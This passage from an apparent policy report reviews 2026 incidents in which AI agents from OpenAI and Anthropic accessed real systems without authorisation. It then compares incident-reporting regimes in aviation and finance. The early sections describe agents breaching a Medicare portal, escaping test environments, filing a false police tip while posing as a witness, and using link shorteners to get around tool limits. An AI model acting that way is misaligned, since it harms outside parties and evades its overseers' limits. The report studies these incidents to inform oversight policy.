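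The government was slow too. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Staff did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of it nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. OpenAI's delays were longer, lasting months rather than days. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September.

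The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the case public on 24 September and questioned the delay (Open Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, 2026). Four days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), apologising for its models' unauthorised access to government websites and for its own response. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI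 sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

### Anthropic's models

Anthropic found its most serious cases by searching its own records. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models including Claude Mythos 5 had gained unauthorised access to real systems while taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

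The search behind this disclosure covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the review found no other cases as severe as the first four. By then the company had notified all affected parties.

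Anthropic attributed the incidents to Claude's behavior as well as to the faulty test environment. It found that Claude had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, on terms that look broader than OpenAI's. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

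In another case, a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found and published the problem. Its test required Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October.

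On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). They fall into four groups: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to get past limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request, but it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

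The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the affected department. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It submitted a false tip on a department website about unsolved murders, and *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that it posed as someone with knowledge of the case. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the incident.

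Anthropic's models also filed 20 applications for temporary US visas through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when the problem came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the October cases minimal, and the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. But the police stressed that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". If only the developer judges severity, a report can easily leave out what an event meant to the people affected.

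### How long disclosure took

Delays in the table run from the first day of each event. A range appears where an event is dated only by month, and a dash appears where the dates do not allow a calculation.

| Case | Event | Detection | Developer's notice to the affected party | First public account naming the developer | Event to notice | Event to public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July, Hugging Face; 19 July, OpenAI | 20 July | 21 July, OpenAI | 9 days | 10 days |
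| RubyGems | 11–12 May | 12 May, RubyGems | None before 11 September, according to the researchers | 11 September, outside researchers | At least 123 days | 123 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, OpenAI | 10 September | 24 September, Australia's prime minister | 83 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Before 30 July | By 30 July, Anthropic | By 9 September | 30 July, Anthropic | – | – |
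| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August, Anthropic | By 9 September | 9 September, Anthropic | 182–251 days | 221–251 days |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Before 4 August | By 4 August, AISI | – | 4 August, AISI | – | – |
| Visa applications | May (1) and August (19) | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October, Anthropic, without naming the agency | At most 161 days for the first, 69 for the others | 131–161 days for the first, 39–69 for the others |
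| False police tip | 18 July | More than two months later, Anthropic | By 9 October | 9 October, Anthropic and the police | At most 83 days | 83 days |

The Medicare delay was 83 days, though press reports often put it at 84 because they combined the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. About 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and another 29 before it sent the email. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period. OpenAI chose to wait during the second, which a deadline for a preliminary notice could have shortened.

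OpenAI disclosed fastest in the case where the victim had already gone public. It told Hugging Face on the same day it connected its agents to the attack, and told the public the next day. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the Medicare incident, and OpenAI took a month to tell the agency. Two cases from one company do not establish a rule, and OpenAI's wish to investigate first may explain some of the difference. But waiting carried a much lower risk of exposure in the Medicare case than in the Hugging Face one.

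Anthropic's July disclosure shows that a company can come forward about incidents it has found itself. Others did so around the same time. According to Gravestein, who writes a newsletter on AI, Meta reported an incident on 6 August and the Chinese developer Moonshot reported one on 7 August. All of these disclosures came after Hugging Face's announcement, when developers had good reason to check their records and less reason to fear being the only one with a problem. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach through a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether developers would have looked as hard, or disclosed as much, if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

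The companies' voluntary disclosures were often very informative. The researchers who studied RubyGems could see the packages but not why the agents had made them, whereas OpenAI and METR could explain how hundreds of agents had coordinated. OpenAI also disclosed that its own staff had dismissed alarms. It presented findings at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, about two weeks after its first announcement, and worked with JFrog to fix the flaws.

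The number of incidents discovered depended on where people looked. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed a break-in that was already about six months old. A developer that searches less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to disclose and may look safer.

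## What aviation shows: compulsory notice, confidential reports and separate investigators

An airline cannot choose whom to tell about a crash or an in-flight fire, or when, as the AI developers in the 2026 cases could. Aviation also has a confidential channel for people who do not want to report themselves to the regulator, and investigators who do not work for the regulator.

### Immediate notice of accidents and listed events

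The US rule is *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR, 1988), usually called Part 830. It requires an aircraft's operator, such as an airline, to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, immediately and by the fastest means available. The duty covers every accident, meaning a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft between the first person boarding and the last person leaving. It also covers listed serious incidents that may have harmed nobody, including an in-flight fire, a flight control failure, a pilot too ill to fly and an airliner landing on a taxiway.

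Many of the definitions are precise. An injury is serious if, for example, it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, and damage to other people's property counts if it exceeds $25,000, so the operator rarely has to decide whether an event was bad enough to report. A few entries need judgement. For example, an alert from the collision-avoidance system counts only if the crew had to obey it to avert a substantial risk of collision.

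The first notice is short. It identifies the aircraft, gives the place, the time and the number of people aboard, killed and seriously injured, and describes what happened as far as the operator knows. The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but after a listed incident it files one only if the NTSB asks. Meanwhile, it must preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings, the maintenance records and its internal memoranda about the event.

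The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), took effect in November 2024. ICAO's previous edition (2020) defined a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and noted that accidents and serious incidents differ "only in the result". This test is more open-ended than the American list, but it also puts the worst near misses under the same compulsory reporting as crashes. A country must not delay notifying other countries because some information is missing.

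### Wider reporting in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) sets a much lower threshold for reporting. It covers any listed type of occurrence that may pose a significant risk to safety, including structural defects, fuel problems, near collisions and mistakes in loading baggage. The duty falls on individuals as well as companies. Pilots in command, air traffic staff, airport safety managers, ground handlers and people who design, build or maintain aircraft must all report, normally to their employer, which passes the details on.

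| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the employer | The individual | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Report to the authority | The organisation | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Preliminary analysis and planned action | The organisation, if it finds a safety risk | 30 days after the individual's report |
| Final analysis | The organisation, where required | Normally three months after the individual's report |
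| Transfer to the EU's central database | The national authority | 30 days after entering the report in its own database |

The two 72-hour periods can run one after the other, so an authority may hear of an event six days after the pilot noticed it. Accidents and serious incidents also fall under a separate EU regulation on investigations. Every organisation and country must also run a voluntary reporting system for events outside the list and for people with no duty to report.

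In return, the Regulation limits punishment. Authorities must not bring proceedings over an unintended breach that they know about only because someone reported it. Employers must not penalise staff who write a report, or are mentioned in one, for what it reveals. National databases must never contain names. EU law calls this a "just culture", in which people are not punished for mistakes that are consistent with their training and experience.

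The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. National criminal law takes precedence, and injured third parties can still sue. According to the Regulation's preamble, a person who deliberately fails to make a required report should also lose protection.

The volume is considerable. In one small European country, Switzerland, the regulator FOCA processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025.

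### The confidential channel

Compulsory reporting works less well for mistakes that only the person who made them knows about. The United States dealt with this problem after TWA Flight 514 crashed on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

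The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It concluded that people would report more if someone else received and analysed the reports, and chose NASA, which knows aviation but cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976 with FAA funding. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA does not ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone, and NASA does not hand them over.

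The FAA also offers an incentive. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will impose no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot lacked the necessary competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

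Because the FAA never sees the report, this waiver matters only when it learns of the violation another way, such as from radar data. Reports about accidents and crimes are not confidential. NASA forwards them, with names, to the FAA and to either the NTSB or the Department of Justice.

Suppose a controller tells a pilot to circle at a radio beacon called Gipper. The pilot turns in the direction shown on the chart, then learns that the controller expected the opposite. The pilot files a report online, or the airline forwards the pilot's internal report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and group it with others about the same event. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up a detail. If the analysts see a hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can correct it, marked as urgent or for information. NASA returns the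 strip of the form that carries the pilot's name and the date of receipt, as proof that the pilot filed in time, and keeps no copy. It adds the more instructive reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

In 2023, NASA sent an alert about charts for the Gipper beacon. An FAA office replied that one of the published charts and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the holding pattern, and that it expected them to be corrected by 5 October. In another case that year, Los Angeles airport replied that its taxiway markings met the standards, but that it would enlarge and move one that crews might misread in bad weather. NASA could not have ordered either change. It also doesn't check whether reports are true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

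The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and, according to AIN (2025), an average of 11,000 a month in 2025. NASA's *Supporting Statement* gives an expected total of about 126,000 reports a year and a processing cost of roughly $3 million, or about $24 a report. Around 85% of the reports come from airlines, which forward them from their own internal systems. Since 1976, NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Most reports are therefore useful mainly as data for studies, training and searches.

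### Why investigators stand apart

The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate anyone, and Annex 13 requires every country to have an investigating authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. One reason is that the regulator may have helped to cause the accident, in which case its own investigators would have to find fault with their employer. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB found that the probable cause included failures by the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk.

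Pilots and engineers who expect a prosecutor to read their statements have reason to say less. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is therefore to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Prosecutors and victims can still bring their own cases, and they compete with investigators for the same evidence. The EU requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance how to balance the needs of justice against the continued supply of safety information. Wei and Heim add that companies are more willing to take part in NTSB investigations because the NTSB has no regulatory power, and that taking part also gives them access to information about the incident.

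The drawback of separate investigators is that they can only recommend changes. The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision, and some were still open six months later, when its chair issued a statement on them (Homendy, 2026). The FAA did close part of the helicopter route after an urgent recommendation.

### Which country investigates

Many accidents involve several countries, and Annex 13 divides the work among them. Suppose a jet designed and built in Brazil and registered to a Kenyan airline crashes in Tanzania. Tanzania must protect the evidence, notify Kenya, Brazil and ICAO, and open an investigation. Kenya and Brazil must supply relevant information, and each may send an accredited representative with technical advisers. Brazil takes part because the people who understand the jet's design are there. According to the history in the 2010 edition of Annex 13, ICAO's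 assembly in 1962 urged countries to notify the country of manufacture and called for a study of how that country's experts could help.

Tanzania could also delegate the investigation to another country or to a regional body. If it neither investigated nor delegated, Kenya or Brazil could ask in writing to take over, and should go ahead with the investigation if it received no reply within 30 days. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, also gives the timetable. For accidents that attract heightened public attention, investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days. The final report should follow within 12 months if possible. Otherwise, investigators must publish a statement of progress on each anniversary of the accident. The other countries have at least 30 days to comment on a draft, and the investigators should attach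 any comments they reject.

Letting the country where an accident happened lead the investigation is a weakness if that country is under suspicion. In 2026, ICAO decided to strengthen the annex's rules on independence after several accidents with suspected links to deliberate interference raised doubts about whether investigators could work freely. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* describes the changes.

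### Has reporting made flying safer?

There is only weak evidence that the NASA system drastically reduced the US fatality rate when it began, although Convergence Analysis (2024) repeats this claim and supporters of AI incident reporting often cite aviation's results. NASA itself describes the number of accidents prevented as "unknowable", but credits the system with contributing to several safety measures. These include crew training that takes account of human error, collision-avoidance equipment and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight. Other things changed at the same time as the system began. In the mid-1970s, for instance, US airlines also had to install devices that warn a crew about to fly into the ground, as TWA 514 did. And since the whole country got the reporting system at once, there is no comparison group.

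European experience also leaves it unclear whether reporting reduces accidents. The EU had a directive on occurrence reporting from 2003, yet the preamble to the 2014 Regulation describes the rate of fatal accidents as fairly constant over the previous decade. The rate was already low, so there was less room for improvement. The Regulation required the European Commission to evaluate by November 2020 how far the new rules had reduced accidents and deaths.

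Yearly accident figures are too erratic to help much. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 12 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, down from 15 in 2024, but deaths rose from 271 to 453, including people on the ground. Counts of reports can mislead too. The number of reports NASA received fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop does not measure the safety of the flights that remained. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for business aviation, concludes that its voluntary reports show where risk is concentrated but cannot measure how much the risk has changed.

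The evidence does support a more modest claim, that reports reveal particular hazards and someone often corrects them. Correction depends on what the receiver does. Before the Washington collision, safety data showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. In one of them, an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing. That near miss led to a working group, which recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Unlike in 1974, when the warning stayed inside one airline, the regulator had the warnings before the 2025 collision and failed to act on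 them.

AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* cites a government audit which found that the FAA had no integrated approach to analysing its runway incursion data and mostly used the data to study individual airports. An AI authority could have the same problem if it budgeted for receiving reports but not for analysts to study them.

### What carries over to AI agents

A short list of reportable events would suit agents. A rule could require notice whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, regardless of harm or fault, as Part 830 does for an in-flight fire. An incomplete first notice would also have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving notice.

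The division of roles in Annex 13 fits the Medicare case too. If a serious incident happens in a country that does not know about it, the country of registry or of the operator must tell that country. Under the same rule, the US government would have had to alert Australia, provided that OpenAI had first told the US government. Australia would then have led the investigation, with American experts advising.

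An independent investigator would fill another gap. METR could examine the Hugging Face attack only by invitation and on OpenAI's terms, whereas the NTSB can investigate an aviation accident without being invited. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency of this kind for AI, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

Confidential reporting is harder to copy for AI. NASA can protect a pilot's identity by deleting the name from a report because thousands of other pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a report that hundreds of agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked a model-hosting site would point to very few companies, even with every name removed.

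Commercial secrecy makes this worse. An airline reveals little by admitting that its crew misread a chart, but an AI developer that explains why an agent misbehaved may have to describe its training methods, unreleased models or weak points in its monitoring, which rivals or attackers could use. In aviation, the EU partly addresses this problem by giving manufacturers and airlines details about their own equipment but normally only anonymised or aggregated information about everyone else's. Anonymising the information would again offer little protection in AI because there are so few developers.

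Aviation also has a common technical language. Part 830 can refer to the loss of more than half of certain cockpit displays because airliners have broadly similar equipment. European databases must use formats compatible with ICAO's standard categories, so an engine failure is filed under the same heading in Portugal and Poland. AI agents have no equivalent. Developers build their scaffolding differently and keep different logs, and no authority certifies a model's design before release as regulators do for aircraft types. An AI reporting regime would have to create its categories while already collecting reports.

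Perhaps the biggest difference is that NASA's reports come from individuals, while most proposals for AI expect reports from companies. Most of the people who report to NASA can describe what they saw or did, and some fear for their licences. Companies have lawyers, investors and competitors to think about. The FAA's waiver would also suit AI developers poorly, because it is meant for a person who makes an occasional honest mistake. A developer that runs agents billions of times might break a rule often enough to fail the five-year condition almost permanently.

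The closest equivalents to pilots are the employees who run and monitor the agents. In May, OpenAI staff saw an agent breaking the rules, and a confidential channel could have let them warn someone outside the company. But a monitoring team may have only a few members, so its managers might easily guess who wrote a report.

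## What finance shows: short deadlines, staged reports and too many filings

In finance, unlike in NASA's system, the duty to report falls mainly on companies. Financial firms report customers whose transactions look criminal, and US firms file millions of these reports a year. Firms also report failures in their own systems, such as an outage or a break-in. These failure reports are far rarer, and firms have only hours or days to file them.

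### Suspicious activity reports

The US rule for banks is eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that:

- the money comes from crime, or someone is trying to disguise where it came from;
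- the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

Attempted transactions count, so the rule covers some near misses. A bank may also report suspicious transactions that fall outside the rule.

Banks must separately report any cash transaction over $10,000. That test is easy to apply, but a customer can evade it by splitting a large deposit into several small ones. The economist Előd Takáts argues that lawmakers left "suspicious" vague to keep criminals from learning exactly what to avoid.

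The bank must file the report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that might justify one, or within 60 if it cannot yet identify a suspect. If the crime is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. It must keep the report and the supporting documents for five years.

Bank staff may not tell the customer that a report exists, and may tell others only with authorisation. If a court subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. The bank may share the underlying facts with another bank so that the two can file jointly.

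In return, the law protects the bank and its staff from liability to anyone for making a report, including a voluntary one. This immunity protects banks from claims by the people they report, unlike the FAA's waiver, which covers pilots' own mistakes. A bank that fails to file a required report still faces a fine.

### How many reports investigators use

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

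There is no official figure for the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this in *Bank Secrecy Act* (GAO, 2022). Congress had told the Justice Department to report how often the filings contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted supplied those statistics. FinCEN therefore could not give banks comprehensive feedback on which reports were useful. The department has since carried out both of GAO's recommendations, but that involved surveying what its agencies could record, which falls well short of producing the statistics.

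GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed between fiscal 2014 and 2023. That figure excludes copies that some agencies use on their own systems. Officials told GAO that cash reports mostly reflect lawful activity. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and eliminated at least 90% of the reports. These figures do not apply to suspicious activity reports, which are more selective.

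An unread report may still be useful later, because investigators mainly search the database for the names of people they already suspect. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators had at least one financial report associated with the main subject. Only 11.7% of their investigations started from such a report, usually a suspicious activity report.

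Critics concentrate on the second figure. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, compares the year's filings of every kind with the number of investigations they started. But the 275 seems to cover only IRS investigations, and it leaves out existing cases that the reports helped with. The comparison therefore understates what the system produces, though the lack of better statistics is a problem for both FinCEN and its critics.

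The reports are expensive to produce. Reporting made up an average of 28% of the cost of complying with US anti-money-laundering rules at 11 banks that GAO studied in 2018.

### Why higher fines can produce worse information

Banks that fear fines may file reports they do not think are worth reading. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models when this would happen. In the model, a bank can pay to check a transaction and then decides whether to report it. The authority sees only whether there is a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting something innocent.

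Suppose, as an illustration, that a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and that its checks classify 90% of each kind correctly. The bank will find 180 transactions suspicious, and half of them will be laundering. Of the 820 that look innocent, 10 will be laundering. Checking costs $9 per transaction, and filing a report costs $100. The authority investigates in proportion to the likelihood of laundering, which here means 82% of reported transactions and 2% of unreported ones.

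Checking everything and reporting the 180 suspicious transactions costs the bank $27,000. If the bank didn't report them, the authority would discover 2% of the 90 laundering cases among those transactions, or 1.8 on average, and fine the bank for each. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the bank only if the fine is at least $15,000 per case.

A fine can also be too high. A transaction that looks innocent has a 1 in 82 chance of being laundering, and the authority has a 1 in 50 chance of discovering laundering that the bank doesn't report. Staying silent about such a transaction therefore carries a 1 in 4,100 risk of a fine. If the fine exceeds $410,000, the expected fine is more than the $100 cost of a report, so the bank does better to report everything.

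| Fine for each unreported case | What the bank does | Reports | Investigations | Laundering cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Checks nothing | 0 | 164 | About 16 |
| $15,000 to $410,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 180 | 164 | 74 |
| Over $410,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 164 | About 16 |

The authority carries out the same number of investigations in each case, but only in the middle row can it use the reports to choose what to investigate. With a very high fine, it catches no more launderers than with no reports, even though the bank has paid for 1,000 of them.

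Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If software cut the cost of a report to $1, the bank would report everything once the fine passed $4,100, but checking would not be worthwhile unless the fine was at least $5,100, so no level of fine would lead the bank to report selectively. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. The paper also recommends lower fines and a period without fines for banks that report well. It also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authority will investigate more and a silent bank will already run a greater risk of being caught.

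Takáts found some support for the model in US data. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks' filings grew about twice as fast after 2001 as in the late 1990s. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999, but those figures include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence. They leave out cases in which a report helped convict a drug dealer or a fraudster of a more serious offence. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks increasingly thought the safest course was to file more reports, whether or not the activity was suspicious. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and presents the policies as suggestions.

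*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more, especially if the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This suggests that pressure from inspectors can raise the number of reports without making them useless, though it doesn't refute the model, in which stronger pressure helps until it becomes excessive.

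The model also assumes that a report can convey only a yes or a no. Real reports contain names, amounts and a narrative, and investigators can search them, so an unnecessary report does less damage than it would if someone had to read every report.

US policy is moving in the direction Takáts recommended. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programmes by their effectiveness instead of "mere technical compliance". Once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators would generally reserve major action for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. The change was still a proposal in October, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

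### Reporting a firm's own failures

Thirty days is too long to wait for a report that a bank's payment system has stopped working. Since 2022, the three main US banking regulators have required a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer incident. An incident is serious if it has materially disrupted services to a large part of the bank's customers or is reasonably likely to, if it threatens a material loss of revenue, or if it could endanger the country's financial stability. The cause does not matter, so a failed software update counts as well as an attack. The bank can give notice by email or telephone and does not have to use a set form.

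The same rule covers companies that provide services to banks. If an incident has disrupted a service for four hours or more, or is likely to, the provider must tell the affected banks as soon as possible.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has a more detailed test. An incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious intrusion that may lead to a loss of data, or meets at least two of six other criteria. Most of these have numerical thresholds. They include:

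- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients;
- an incident lasting over 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a critical function;
- an effect in at least two member states;
- costs above €100,000.

The firm must send an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

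The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a different purpose, which is to inform investors. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). They must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The SEC does not let companies unreasonably delay deciding whether an incident is material, but the US Attorney General can delay disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

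Suppose a bank operates in the EU and the United States and has shares listed in New York. At 9:00 on Monday, its staff notice an agent corrupting payment instructions and take the payment service offline. By 15:00 the service has been down for six hours, costs have passed €100,000, and the bank decides the incident meets both the EU and the US banking tests. On Tuesday it concludes the incident is also material to investors.

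| Deadline | Report | What the bank must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 19:00 | EU initial notification | What happened, when the bank noticed, and which criteria the incident met |
| Wednesday, 03:00 | Notice to the US banking regulator | Word that a serious incident has occurred |
| Thursday, 19:00 | EU intermediate report | Affected systems and clients, progress of the recovery, temporary fixes |
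| The following Monday | Public SEC filing | Nature, scope, timing and likely impact, with later amendments for what is still unknown |
| One month after the intermediate report | EU final report | Root cause, permanent fix, total costs |

In the early reports, the bank only has to include what it can know at the time, and it has over a month to report the root cause. If the bank later finds that the incident was less serious than it thought, it can tell the EU authority to reclassify the incident. A false alarm therefore does little harm, which makes a four-hour deadline more reasonable.

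A deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. The 36-hour and four-business-day deadlines both start when the company decides that the incident is serious enough, so a company that takes a week to decide can report a week later. DORA's 24-hour limit is stricter because it normally starts when the company becomes aware of the incident.

The results so far are difficult to judge. US banking regulators expected about 150 notices a year when they adopted the 36-hour rule, but the notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check that estimate. DORA requires the European supervisory authorities to publish a yearly summary of major incidents, including their number, nature and costs, without naming firms.

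In their public SEC filings, some companies used the heading for mandatory disclosures to report incidents that they had not found to be material. In May 2024, five months after the requirement took effect, Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC's corporation finance division, encouraged companies to report such incidents under a different heading so that investors would not mistake minor incidents for serious ones.

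Criminals have also tried to exploit the requirement. In November 2023, before it came into force, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack. Banking associations petitioned the SEC in 2025 to drop the requirement, partly because attackers could use it for extortion. A confidential notice to a regulator carries much less of this risk.

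### A database built on trading records

None of these rules was written for AI. *Bubble, Bubble, AI’s Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes a global database of AI incidents in financial markets, built on post-trade reporting, in which firms send regulators the details of completed trades. The paper identifies 20 cases of trading errors since 2010, found on regulators' websites, that it attributes to AI-driven systems. None appeared in four public AI incident databases. This is good evidence that public databases miss such errors, which firms report to regulators in confidence and journalists may never hear about.

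Only regulators would enter incidents, and part of the database would be public. An incident would qualify if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5%, or pushed trading volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. Each record would have 15 fields, including the type of asset, the region, the share of trading done by AI, the type of AI system, whether a person was supervising it and whether a safety mechanism activated. The database would give volumes as percentages and leave out dates and times, so readers could not identify the firm or reconstruct its strategy.

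Gupta and colleagues tested the design on 2,999 synthetic records that they generated from the 20 real cases. They concluded that the type of AI system affects trading more than the region does, and that risks spread uniformly across regions. The test cannot support either conclusion about real markets, because the synthetic records contain only patterns from the 20 cases and whatever the generating software added. Generating more records adds no evidence. Even within these data, the statistical model explained only 3% of the variation. The conclusion that risks spread uniformly rests on finding no statistically significant difference between regions, which does not show that the regions are alike.

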